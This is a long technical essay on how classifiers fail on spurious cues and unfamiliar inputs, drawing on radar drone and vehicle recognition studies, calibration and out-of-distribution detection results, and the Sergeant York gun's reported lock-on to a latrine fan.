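The same argument applies to the fan. Suppose the intended cue is a helicopter's blade-tip speed and the spurious cue is the presence of any rotating blades. If both cues match the label in every training recording, a rule based on either has zero training error, so the error gives no reason to prefer one. Only a recording in which the cues disagree, such as one of a fan, can separate the rules. If one object in 10,000 is a fan, a random sample of 5,000 recordings has a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, a rule that misclassifies only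 that recording is still right on 99.98% of the sample. If the recordings all come from a test range with no fans, collecting more of them there won't help.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the rule the network learns then depends on the assumptions built into the model rather than on the error. Their network had a separate weight for every pixel, so it could easily use position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture and could not have taken that shortcut. More data of the same kind won't help, just as more pictures of waterbirds in front of water wouldn't teach a network to ignore the water. In radar images of vehicles, the ground around the vehicle can be a similar cue.

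A hand-written rule can have the same flaw. An engineer might tell a radar to report a helicopter if the echo has a strong stationary part, Doppler shifts on both sides of it and regular flashes. Every hovering helicopter meets these criteria, given a long enough look, and so does a fan. The rule lists what helicopters have in common, which is much easier to find out than what everything else lacks. (Broad criteria for what counted as a missile played a part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.)

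The engineer could also require a tip speed between 150 and 250 metres per second, which would exclude fans, small drones and wind turbines. But the radar would then miss helicopters whenever it couldn't measure the full Doppler spread, and somebody who fears a missed attack may prefer the broad rule. People can at least read a written rule and think of other objects that satisfy it, which they can't do directly with a few million network weights.

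### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual fix for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by one number, the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature using labelled examples held out of training, so they need to know in advance what the inputs will be like in use.

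The two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated, with exactly the right probabilities for objects from the two classes, yet it is 99.9994% sure at x = 6. A temperature of 2 would lower that to 99.75%, but it would also lower the confidence at x = 1 from 88% to 73%. At any temperature, the classifier is more confident about the extreme reading at x = 6 than about the typical one at x = 1.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on satellite images with simulated cloud. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, the gap under medium cloud was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.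 In the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy was 15%, and leaving out the least confident tenth of the answers hardly improved it. The test was favourable in one respect, because the right answer was always among the classes the network could choose from.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection adds a second score that measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score too low. In the two-class example, a limit of three standard deviations from the nearer mean would reject x = 6 and keep nearly all members of both classes.

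The method works only if unknown objects lie far from known ones by its measure of resemblance. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied when a system trained only on known inputs can learn to detect unknown ones. Perfect detection is impossible if the two kinds overlap. Even if they don't, no method works in every case, because a finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries. Learning becomes possible if there is a guaranteed minimum gap between known and unknown inputs. Such a gap is plausible for benchmark pictures of unrelated things, but nobody can guarantee one between helicopters and every other machine.

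Researchers report two figures for detectors. The first is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. The second, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random known input as more familiar than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that belong to none of its 1,000 classes despite their official labels. These pictures are natural lookalikes, because people had once mistaken them for known classes. The researchers combined eight image classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the pictures as known classes. On an easier set of unfamiliar plants, one of the same classifiers accepted only 1.2%.

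In *TriScore* (2026), three of the stronger detectors accepted 48% to 50% of unknowns on average over four tests, but the rate varied widely between tests. A detector that used the highest raw score accepted about 9% of unknown handwritten digits but 75% of unknown objects in one set of small photographs. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) favours raw scores over probabilities, because softmax hides how large the scores were. In the *TriScore* tests, however, probabilities did worse than raw scores on the digits but slightly better on the photographs.

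Radar results also vary widely. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a classifier for aircraft range profiles, which record echo strength along the line of sight. In a test with nine known and three unknown aircraft types, its accuracy was 96.3% on the known types, and its AUROC for detecting the unknown types was 0.905.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated the blade echoes of five kinds of drone and the wing echoes of birds. Their best classifier was 91.1% accurate on known classes, but its AUROC for detecting two unknown drones was 0.557, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. In another run, with a racing drone as the only unknown, the AUROC was 0.245, which means the classifier usually rated that drone as more familiar than the classes it had trained on.

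Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on their method's ability to sort the two unknown drones into separate groups almost perfectly. This sorting is useful only once something has recognised the drones as unknown. It got much worse with three unknown classes, which they attribute to overlapping blade rates. A small fixed-wing drone gives 140 to 240 flashes a second, and a DJI Phantom 4 gives 140 to 170. An extractor fan with 190 flashes a second also falls within the fixed-wing drone's range.

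Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring won't solve this. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that shares a feature with cats. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats.

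They also measured how much of the error a better detector could remove. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on features of both known and unknown pictures, which gave it information that no real detector has. It still couldn't fully separate the two kinds, and even with the largest network, an error of more than 5% remained on a difficult set. Better features reduce this error, but slowly. The paper's title is perhaps too sweeping, since detectors do well on unfamiliar plants, but the evidence supports it for lookalikes.

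### An added "unknown" class

The obvious correction is to add a "none of these" class to the sum. In the two-class example, suppose one object in 100 belongs to this third class, and its x is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50. The table compares the original classifier with a temperature-scaled version and a version that includes the third class.

| Input x | Standard deviations from nearer mean | Confidence in second class | With temperature 2 | Probability of "unknown" with third class |
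|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.75% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5 | 99.9994% | 99.75% | 99.3% |

The third class solves the problem at x = 6, but adding it requires assumptions about how common unknown objects are and which values they produce. If unknown objects actually cluster around x = 1, the classifier gives each of them only about a 0.04% probability of being unknown, so the third class doesn't help.

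A neural network gets this information from examples. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that collecting more examples can't fully solve this problem, because there may be infinitely many unknown classes and nobody can list them all.

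Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how the choice of added names affects a classifier's ability to reject unknown objects. They used models that match pictures to words, and added names of things outside the 1,000 known classes. With names from a general dictionary, the models accepted 74.6% of the unknown pictures on average. With names that a language model had proposed as close relatives of each known class, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best model reached about 51%. With the correct names of the unknown objects, the average was 13.8% and the best result 6.0%. The models could already distinguish most of the lookalikes from the known classes, but they needed the lookalikes' names, which in practice nobody has in advance.

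Offering the option in words doesn't guarantee that a model will use it either. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about pictures. When "none of the above" was the only right answer to questions about bird species, one model chose it 3.2% of the time and the other 17.7%. On a set of dog pictures, both chose it almost every time if the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. When the right species was on the list, adding "none of the above" also reduced the second model's accuracy from 61.4% to 55.7%.

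### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If the members disagree about an input, the system can treat it as unfamiliar. This method doesn't require examples of unknown objects, but it works only if the members differ on them, and they may not. Networks trained on the two classes at −1 and +1 might learn log-odds from 1.8x to 2.2x. At x = 6 they would all give the second class a probability of at least 99.998%.

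*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also explains that disagreement between ensemble members does not directly compare an input with the training data. Members that have converged on similar solutions show little uncertainty even when their shared answer is wrong. If every member has learned the same shortcut, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right. Li and colleagues add that more training data from the known classes makes the members agree more, so disagreement becomes a weaker warning as the classifier gets better at its ordinary task.

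Ensembles help on standard tests. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), one ensemble method's AUROC on pictures of house numbers rose from 0.943 to 0.953 with ten networks instead of five. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed calibrated under changed conditions while temperature scaling did not. But Lehmann and colleagues found only a partial benefit under medium cloud, and for one network the ensemble made calibration worse in the heaviest cloud.

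In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks on radar images to recognise ten ground vehicles and reject three others, then tested them on vehicles that were missing from the training data. When all the training images were simulated, going from one network to 25 lowered the AUROC for detecting unknown vehicles from 0.823 to 0.797, and accuracy on the ten known vehicles fell from 43% to 35%. Flynn and colleagues suggest that combining poor models only reinforced their errors. Including 250 real images in the training data raised a single network's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.912, a larger gain than the further rise to 0.952 from using 25 networks.

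### Objects that look ordinary in every measurement

All four remedies work on the features that the sensor measures and the network keeps. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) notes that distance-based methods cannot reliably separate an unknown object that falls among the typical members of a known class. Such an object isn't an outlier, so a detector has nothing unusual to find.

For example, the extractor fan and the small drone from the radar calculations both have a tip speed of about 40 metres per second and produce 190 flashes a second. If those are the only features, measuring them doesn't change the odds that the echo came from a drone rather than a fan. Near a building with nine such fans for every drone, the correct confidence in "drone" is 10%, and further processing of the same two numbers can't improve on it. A classifier trained only on drones and birds would report nearly 100%, and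 an out-of-distribution detector would not flag the echo as unfamiliar.

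## Experiments on what radar classifiers rely on

A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water should still do well when the bird is erased from the image. Engineers can run the same test on radar images by erasing the vehicle to make a background-only control. On the best-known collection of such images, a modern network still correctly identifies the erased vehicle almost three-quarters of the time. The background is harder to separate in data from radars that recognise drones by their blades, so researchers mostly change the drone, the bird or the site instead.

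### Radar images of vehicles

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually on an aircraft or satellite, combines echoes from many positions along its path as if one very long antenna had received them. It can image the ground by day or night and in any weather, and the images discussed here show details as small as 30 cm. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where its body blocks the beam. The rest of the image is called clutter and is mostly the speckled echo of soil and vegetation.

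MSTAR, a public set of radar images from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA, has been the usual test of vehicle recognition for more than 25 years. It contains ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. A classifier trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then labels 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks label about 99% of these test images correctly.

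The change of angle is small, and the ground hardly changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that all the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass can still affect the echo. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass in both sets of images, a classifier could learn the patches. It is hard to check whether this happened because, as Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the collection details that might explain the link are not public.

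### Recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

Shaya traces the discovery to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, who showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against assuming similar scores in real conditions. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017), Belloni, Balleri and colleagues cited good results on images with the vehicles hidden as a sign of bias in the data. MSTAR was still the standard test then, over a decade after the problem became public.

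In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues measured how much each part of an image mattered to one network. They trained the network on whole images, then divided each test image into vehicle, shadow and clutter and blacked out the parts in every combination.

| Visible parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
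| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR70, a personnel carrier, 70% of the time from clutter alone and 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the truck 97% of the time from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may answer "truck" when unsure.

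The network was not trained on images with black patches, so some of the loss in these figures may come from the patch itself rather than from the missing information. Replacing the clutter avoids this problem. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues did this on MSTAR, accuracy fell to 50–60%.

The table doesn't directly give the clutter's share of the 98%. Adding clutter to the vehicle and shadow raises accuracy by 65 points, but clutter on its own is only 13 points better than chance. Li and colleagues dealt with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages what each player adds over every order in which the team could assemble. With three regions, the clutter's contribution is

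φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

Here C, T and S stand for clutter, target (the vehicle) and shadow, v is the classifier's result when only the listed regions are visible, and ∅ means that none are. For example, with the percentages in the table and 10% for a fully hidden image, the four terms are 4.3, 5.2, 1.8 and 21.7, which give the clutter 33 points. The same calculation gives the vehicle 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5. The three values add up to 88 points, the difference between 10% and 98%, so the clutter's share is 37.5%.

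Li and colleagues applied the formula to each network's raw score for the correct class, rather than to its accuracy, and filled the hidden regions with faint noise. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the score. Test accuracy evidently did not indicate how much a network relied on clutter. The network with the highest clutter share was the most accurate, at 98.2%, and the vehicle accounted for only 27% of its score. The network with the lowest clutter share was 97.2% accurate.

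Li and colleagues also found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's differs between vehicle types, in much the same pattern in the training and test images. For the four types with the lowest ratio, the vehicle made a negative contribution to one network's score for the right answer. When they rescaled the clutter at random, so that the ratio no longer depended on the type, the clutter's share of the contribution to the networks' scores fell, which confirms that the ratio was one of the cues. But the larger networks still used the clutter, presumably through its texture, which the rescaling didn't change.

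### Removing the vehicle in training as well

Shaya hid parts of the images in training as well as in testing, so the networks could get used to the blank area. Their scores therefore measure how much information the visible part holds. Shaya compared four inputs:

- the full image
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square set to zero
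- the mask position only, a map of which pixels were blank, with no radar data.

The map is a check on whether the position of the blank square could reveal the vehicle's type, since vehicles are not always in the centre of the picture. The square was the same size for every vehicle within a test, so it could not reveal how big the vehicle was. For each input, Shaya trained a modern network called ConvNeXt-Small three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

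Besides MSTAR, the study used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. Its creators wanted to avoid the link between vehicle and background that resulted from MSTAR's use of a single grass field. One official test splits the images at random, so the same scenes appear in training and testing. Another uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and a factory site, an urban area and woodland for testing.

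| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network reached 73.3% accuracy when a blank square hid everything except a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the image. Shrinking the square to show more ground raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the background clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, which has more varied scenes, accuracy from the background alone was still 25 times that of guessing.

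The end of a vehicle's shadow may sometimes fall outside the blank square, because a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 9 metres long when the radar is at 15 degrees. But shadows should remain at least partly useful in a new scene, and in the new scene the background-only score was barely higher than the score from the mask's position.

Near-duplicates are a more serious concern. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so Shaya declined to make any new random splits. But the official same-scenes test of ATRNet-STAR is itself a random split, so the training and test images may show the same patch of ground from nearly the same direction. The 63.3% probably overstates how well a network could identify vehicles from the background if the radar returned to the same sites on another day.

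A high background-only score shows that the ground is enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is also visible. Tests in new scenes provide better evidence of that. Networks trained on full images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Networks trained only on the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes and did better than the full-image networks in all three. It is hard to explain why including the rest of the image would lower accuracy unless the full-image networks were using the ground.

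Most of the loss has some other cause, though. Vehicle-only accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may still come from the ground, because about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" square lies outside the median vehicle's bounding box (the square is 80 pixels wide and the box is 45). Walls and trees could also change the vehicle's own echo by blocking or reflecting the beam.

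### A model pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs. Shaya tested whether pretraining on radar images instead would make a network rely more on the vehicle. The test used SARATR-X, a foundation model (a network pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it). SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts of them.

On full images, the model matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, beating ConvNeXt in every seed. In new scenes, it scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Shaya suggests that a model learns a lot about terrain texture by filling in hidden parts, but did not test this.

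Shaya concludes that the foundation model relies more on the background than ConvNeXt does. The scores show only that it can extract more from the background when given nothing else. In new scenes, it scores 9.3 points lower on full images than on the vehicle alone, compared with 8.0 points lower for ConvNeXt, which only weakly supports Shaya's conclusion. The comparison covers one foundation model and one training recipe. The benchmark's creators got the opposite ranking of the two networks after a change of scene, so that ranking probably depends on the recipe.

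The main experiments also have limits. They use only image brightness, not phase or polarisation, and blank pixels are artificial even when a network has trained on them. Shaya capped the training data for the same-scenes test at 800 images per vehicle, which is why the full-image score is below the 96.0% that the benchmark's creators report for ConvNeXt. But the main effect does not depend on one architecture. A small network trained from scratch on MSTAR scored 80.6% on full images and 61.8% with the vehicle removed.

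### When the library lacks some vehicles at one angle

A radar's viewing angle can also become a cue. Whether or not it does, accuracy falls sharply as the test angle moves away from the training angles. With 230 training images per vehicle, Shaya's networks averaged about 57% accuracy when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

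In practice, a recognition system's image library covers most vehicles at most angles but has gaps. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images of all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then testing the networks on images taken at 60 degrees. Shaya ran the experiment four times, leaving out a different ten vehicles at 60 degrees each time, so that every vehicle was left out once.

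The networks recognised the missing vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees. Adding correct images of other vehicles therefore more than halved accuracy on the missing ones. The networks labelled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as one of the 30 library vehicles, compared with 75% for uniform guessing. These labels made up about 98% of the errors.

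Shaya's explanation is that the network learns to treat the look of a steep viewing angle as a sign that the vehicle is one of the 30. This spurious feature comes from how the library was compiled rather than from the ground, so a background-only control would not reveal it. A check on the library vehicles, which the networks recognised 68.6% of the time at the same angle, would not reveal it either.

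The effect was much smaller when the angles were closer. Accuracy on missing vehicles fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a 30-degree gap, and from 71.0% to 68.6% at 15 degrees. Shaya tried only three pairs of angles and one way of grouping the vehicles. At the 45-degree gap, individual runs ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending mostly on which vehicles were missing. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. The test was also easier in one respect, because the right answer was always on the network's list.

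### Unfamiliar drones and birds

Gong and colleagues report that commercial drone radars recognise drones mainly by micro-Doppler combined with how the object moves. Birds are the main source of confusion for these radars.

Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, simulated the echoes of six drones and nine birds at a mobile-phone base station that doubles as a radar. Their network classified each object as "drone" or "bird" from two images, one of its micro-Doppler spectrum and one of its profile along the line of sight. After training on all 15 types, it was more than 98% accurate on each. They then trained it on two four-rotor drones, a crow and an eagle, and later on a broader set of three drones and three birds. The table gives the percentage of images that each version labelled "drone".

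| Object | Trained on 2 drones and 2 birds | Trained on 3 drones and 3 birds |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Avata, four rotors | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| DJI Inspire 2, four rotors | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| Six-rotor drone | 66.8% | 99.2% (in training set) |
| Ehang passenger aircraft, eight rotors | 4.5% | 99.7% (in training set) |
| Parrot | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Seagull | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| Owl | 2.1% | 6.1% |

With the narrow training set, the network classified an aircraft big enough to carry passengers as a bird 95.5% of the time. Luo and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise from four rotors to more. But the aircraft is also much larger than the other drones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the number of rotors. A paired test could separate them by changing only the number of rotors in the simulation.

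The broader training set includes both of the aircraft that had caused trouble, so the problem may appear solved only because the network had now trained on them. Among the types that remained unfamiliar, the network mistook far fewer parrots for drones but more owls, and it missed about one Avata image in nine after previously missing almost none.

A classifier that can reject unknown objects might avoid such errors, but the detectors that Kulhandjian and Aslanyan simulated remained weak when the number of unknown types rose to three. Their own method was then 97.3% accurate on the known types, but its AUROC was 0.564, against 0.5 for guessing. The highest AUROC in any of their tests was 0.630, from a rival method that was only 75.1% accurate on known types. The results were also too unstable to be a good basis for choosing a method. Two of the experiments held out the same pair of drones,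 yet their method had an AUROC of 0.557 in one and 0.489 in the other, while the rival scored 0.455 and 0.630.

### Cues that have nothing to do with blades

Simulations leave out many accidental features of real data collection. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026) used measured echoes from drones, birds and metal reflectors in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors*. They found that the drone recordings were on average 4.6 times as long as the bird recordings. Three-quarters of the drone recordings were longer than 56 on the paper's scale, and three-quarters of the bird recordings were shorter than 41. A rule using only recording length, which called everything longer than 50 a drone, would therefore be right for at least 75% of each group.

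To keep classifiers from relying on recording length, Mustafa and colleagues cropped the recordings to a common length and excluded padding from the calculations. Their classifiers still averaged 91.6%. They also kept pieces of the same recording from appearing in both the training and test sets. But they tested robustness by adding noise to the same recordings rather than by using another radar or site, so they may have missed other spurious features specific to this dataset.

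White (2023) asked how well a radar could separate drones from birds without using signals from the drones' blades. At the long wavelengths of the L band, drones with small propellers often lack strong blade lines, depending on the range and frequency. A simple classifier that used only the Doppler shifts from the body was 83% accurate on single objects. A neural network was 89% accurate on a larger, more varied set. The scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a classifier given micro-Doppler data can do fairly well without recognising blades.

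### Changes of range, site and person

Agrebi, Neyt and Horlin (2025) simulated greater distances by adding noise to drone signatures. Their refined method, described in *Tackling the effect of noise in the context of a neural network* (2025), kept its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, above 0.9 over a wide range of noise levels. But added noise doesn't reproduce the extra echoes from ground, birds and machinery that a radar picks up around a distant drone because the beam widens as it travels.

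*Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports tests in a city, where detection rates with a clear line of sight ranged from 60% for the smallest drone to 97% for the easiest to detect. Drones with plastic propellers were harder to detect. Losing the line of sight lowered the rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points for the three drones tested both ways. A single detection rate for "drones" would therefore depend strongly on which models were tested.

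Experiments on people's movements have gone further in holding out whole conditions. *Ambiguity-Resolved Micro-Doppler Construction for Asynchronous Bistatic Sensing* (2026) compares several ways of preparing wireless signals for a classifier, using 105,624 samples. Each test leaves one condition out of training, for example by training at four locations and testing at a fifth. In new surroundings, the proposed micro-Doppler method was 94.6% accurate, while an alternative based on the ratio of two channel measurements was 54.3% accurate. A classifier can stay accurate at a new site if preprocessing removes most of what is specific to the site. *Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports less encouraging results for people behind a wall, with micro-Doppler accuracy of 84.3% in validation and 83.3% and 72.2% on two further test sets.

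### From a cue to a false-alarm rate

Testers can learn which cue a classifier uses by removing or replacing one part of its input, and they can test an AI agent in much the same way by changing the text it reads. To predict how often the cue will cause errors in service, they need more information, most importantly about what will pass in front of the sensor.

In *AirGuard*, the network with the narrow training set mistook 10.6% of seagull images and 1.9% of pigeon images for drones. At those rates, a radar that takes one look at each bird would raise about 4 false alarms a day at an inland site passed by 200 pigeons a day, and about 21 at a coastal site passed by 200 gulls. Repeated looks at each bird would change both figures, but calculating the new ones would require knowing how likely the network is to repeat a mistake on the same bird.

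The reliability of a drone report also depends on how common drones are. In the city tests, the classifier recognised 87% of drones, 81% of its drone reports were correct, and its overall accuracy was 86%. If its only answers were "drone" and "not drone", these figures imply that about 42% of the test cases were drones and that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. At a site where one object in a hundred is a drone, only about 6% of its drone reports would be correct, even if the other objects were no harder to distinguish from drones than those in the test.

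Luo and colleagues, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, and Mustafa and colleagues all used drones and birds, and Mustafa and colleagues added metal reflectors. None of the studies included a fan or any other fixed machine with blades, so their results give no error rate for one. Such machines could easily confuse a classifier more than birds or reflectors do.

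## The Sergeant York gun and the latrine fan

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that Ford Aerospace built for the US Army. During a test in the early 1980s, one of these guns reportedly locked on to a latrine's exhaust fan. People often say the radar mistook the fan for a helicopter's rotor. There is fair evidence for the lock-on, but this explanation is a guess.

### How much the gun did by itself

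The Army wanted the gun, also called DIVAD (for "division air defense"), to protect tanks near the front line. The Congressional Budget Office's *Army Air Defense for Forward Areas* (1986) describes the main threat as helicopters that could attack from five or six kilometres away at heights as low as 20 metres. To save time, Ford built the gun largely from existing parts, including an old tank chassis, two 40 mm cannon and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's.

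According to *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989), the Sergeant York's most automatic mode was Radar Auto. In this mode, the computer ranked the targets, turned the turret towards the most threatening one in range and calculated where to aim. When a solid cue appeared on the display, a crew member decided whether to pull the trigger. Crews in the 1985 trials mostly avoided Radar Auto and controlled the turret themselves, because in that mode it could swing round with little or no warning.

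The display had symbols for fixed-wing aircraft, helicopters and ground vehicles, but none for unknown objects. When the crew aimed by eye with the laser rangefinder, the display showed a fast air target as a fixed-wing aircraft and a slow one as a helicopter, so the helicopter symbol indicated little more than low speed. If the radar modes used a similar rule, the gun could have labelled a fan a helicopter without software that recognised rotor blades.

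The gun's check for friendly aircraft would not have ruled out a fan either. Such checks send a coded radio signal and wait for the aircraft's transponder to answer. A fan has no transponder, so it would fail the check just as an enemy aircraft would.

### Finding a helicopter that hovers

The radar used the Doppler shift to pick out moving objects, so it had trouble with hovering helicopters. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote in the Washington Monthly in November 1984 that the radar couldn't track a hovering helicopter, even though the computer could aim at one. He also wrote that the radar could track a manoeuvring aircraft, but the computer couldn't predict where it would go next.

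Ground clutter made the task harder. A helicopter 20 metres up and five kilometres away is only about a quarter of a degree above the horizontal, so a radar beam aimed at it also covers the ground, trees and buildings below. A fan three metres up on a building 750 metres away is at the same angle, so a radar that has to search that low for helicopters will also pick up fans.

Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* states that the radar was neither designed nor adapted to cope with ground clutter. That is probably too strong, since a fighter's radar has to find aircraft against the ground below, though it can do so by discarding slow echoes. Major Michael Ditton reports in a case study in the Army's journal for military lawyers (Department of the Army, 1988) that radar test results were disappointing when the Army added clutter and electronic countermeasures.

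### The drone with four reflectors

In July 1984 the Army tested the gun against a hovering target. According to Ditton, the Army had no suitable helicopter, so it fixed a drone at a set height and turned the rotors with electric motors. The radar could not detect the drone. Easterbrook reports that the testers had fitted it with a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and sends them back towards the radar, but one lens was not enough. They eventually used four, and the gun scored a hit.

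Army officers said the drone's echo needed strengthening because the drone was about the size of a Huey, and Soviet attack helicopters were larger. A Pentagon radar expert, whom Easterbrook does not name, replied that the lenses amplified the echo many times more than this required. The Army's reason is sound in principle, but it justifies only enough amplification to match the measured or estimated echo of a Soviet helicopter, not adding lenses until the gun finds the drone.

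The change from one lens to four was in effect a crude paired test, and it suggests that the gun's response depended on the strength of the echo. The hit is therefore weak evidence about helicopters without lenses. The drone also stayed still, with no jammers or other aircraft nearby. The General Accounting Office's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, called the July results inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the numbers too small.

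The lenses also complicate the usual explanation of the radar's weakness. A lens on a motionless drone returns an echo with no Doppler shift, and a radar that rejects everything stationary should discard it. The radar may have picked up the drone because it swayed or because its turning rotor interrupted the echo. Or the radar may have let very strong stationary echoes through, in which case a fan's metal housing might have been enough for a lock-on even with the blades at rest.

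### One sentence in a magazine

Easterbrook describes the incident in one sentence: "During a test one DIVAD locked on to a latrine fan." He credits Michael Duffy of the trade publication *Defense Week* with breaking the story, and says Ford officials called Duffy and asked him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead.

Ford's request is the best evidence that something happened. The company disputed the word "latrine" but accepted the fan, even though its contract worth billions gave it good reason to deny the whole event if it could. But the account of the call also comes from Easterbrook, who had been criticising the gun in print since 1982, so it isn't independent confirmation.

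Ditton repeats the story in a footnote and cites only Easterbrook. He dates the event to November 1982, "after the first DIVADs came off the production line". These details conflict, because the General Accounting Office dates the first production delivery to March 1984. If the month is right, the gun was a prototype, perhaps in the engineering test that the contractor ran from April to December 1982. If it was a production gun, the event happened in 1984. The month may be a mistake, since Easterbrook's article appeared in a November issue.

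Writing later in an engineering magazine, Adam (1987) warns in the abstract of *The Sergeant York gun* that not all the published stories about the gun are "necessarily true", and gives the fan as one of two examples. In the other, the gun swung towards a reviewing stand full of officers during a demonstration in February 1982. Adam doesn't specify in the abstract which of the two is doubtful, or why. The abstract also cites news reports that the radar mistook the whirling metal fan for the blades of an attack helicopter, a cause that Easterbrook's sentence doesn't include.

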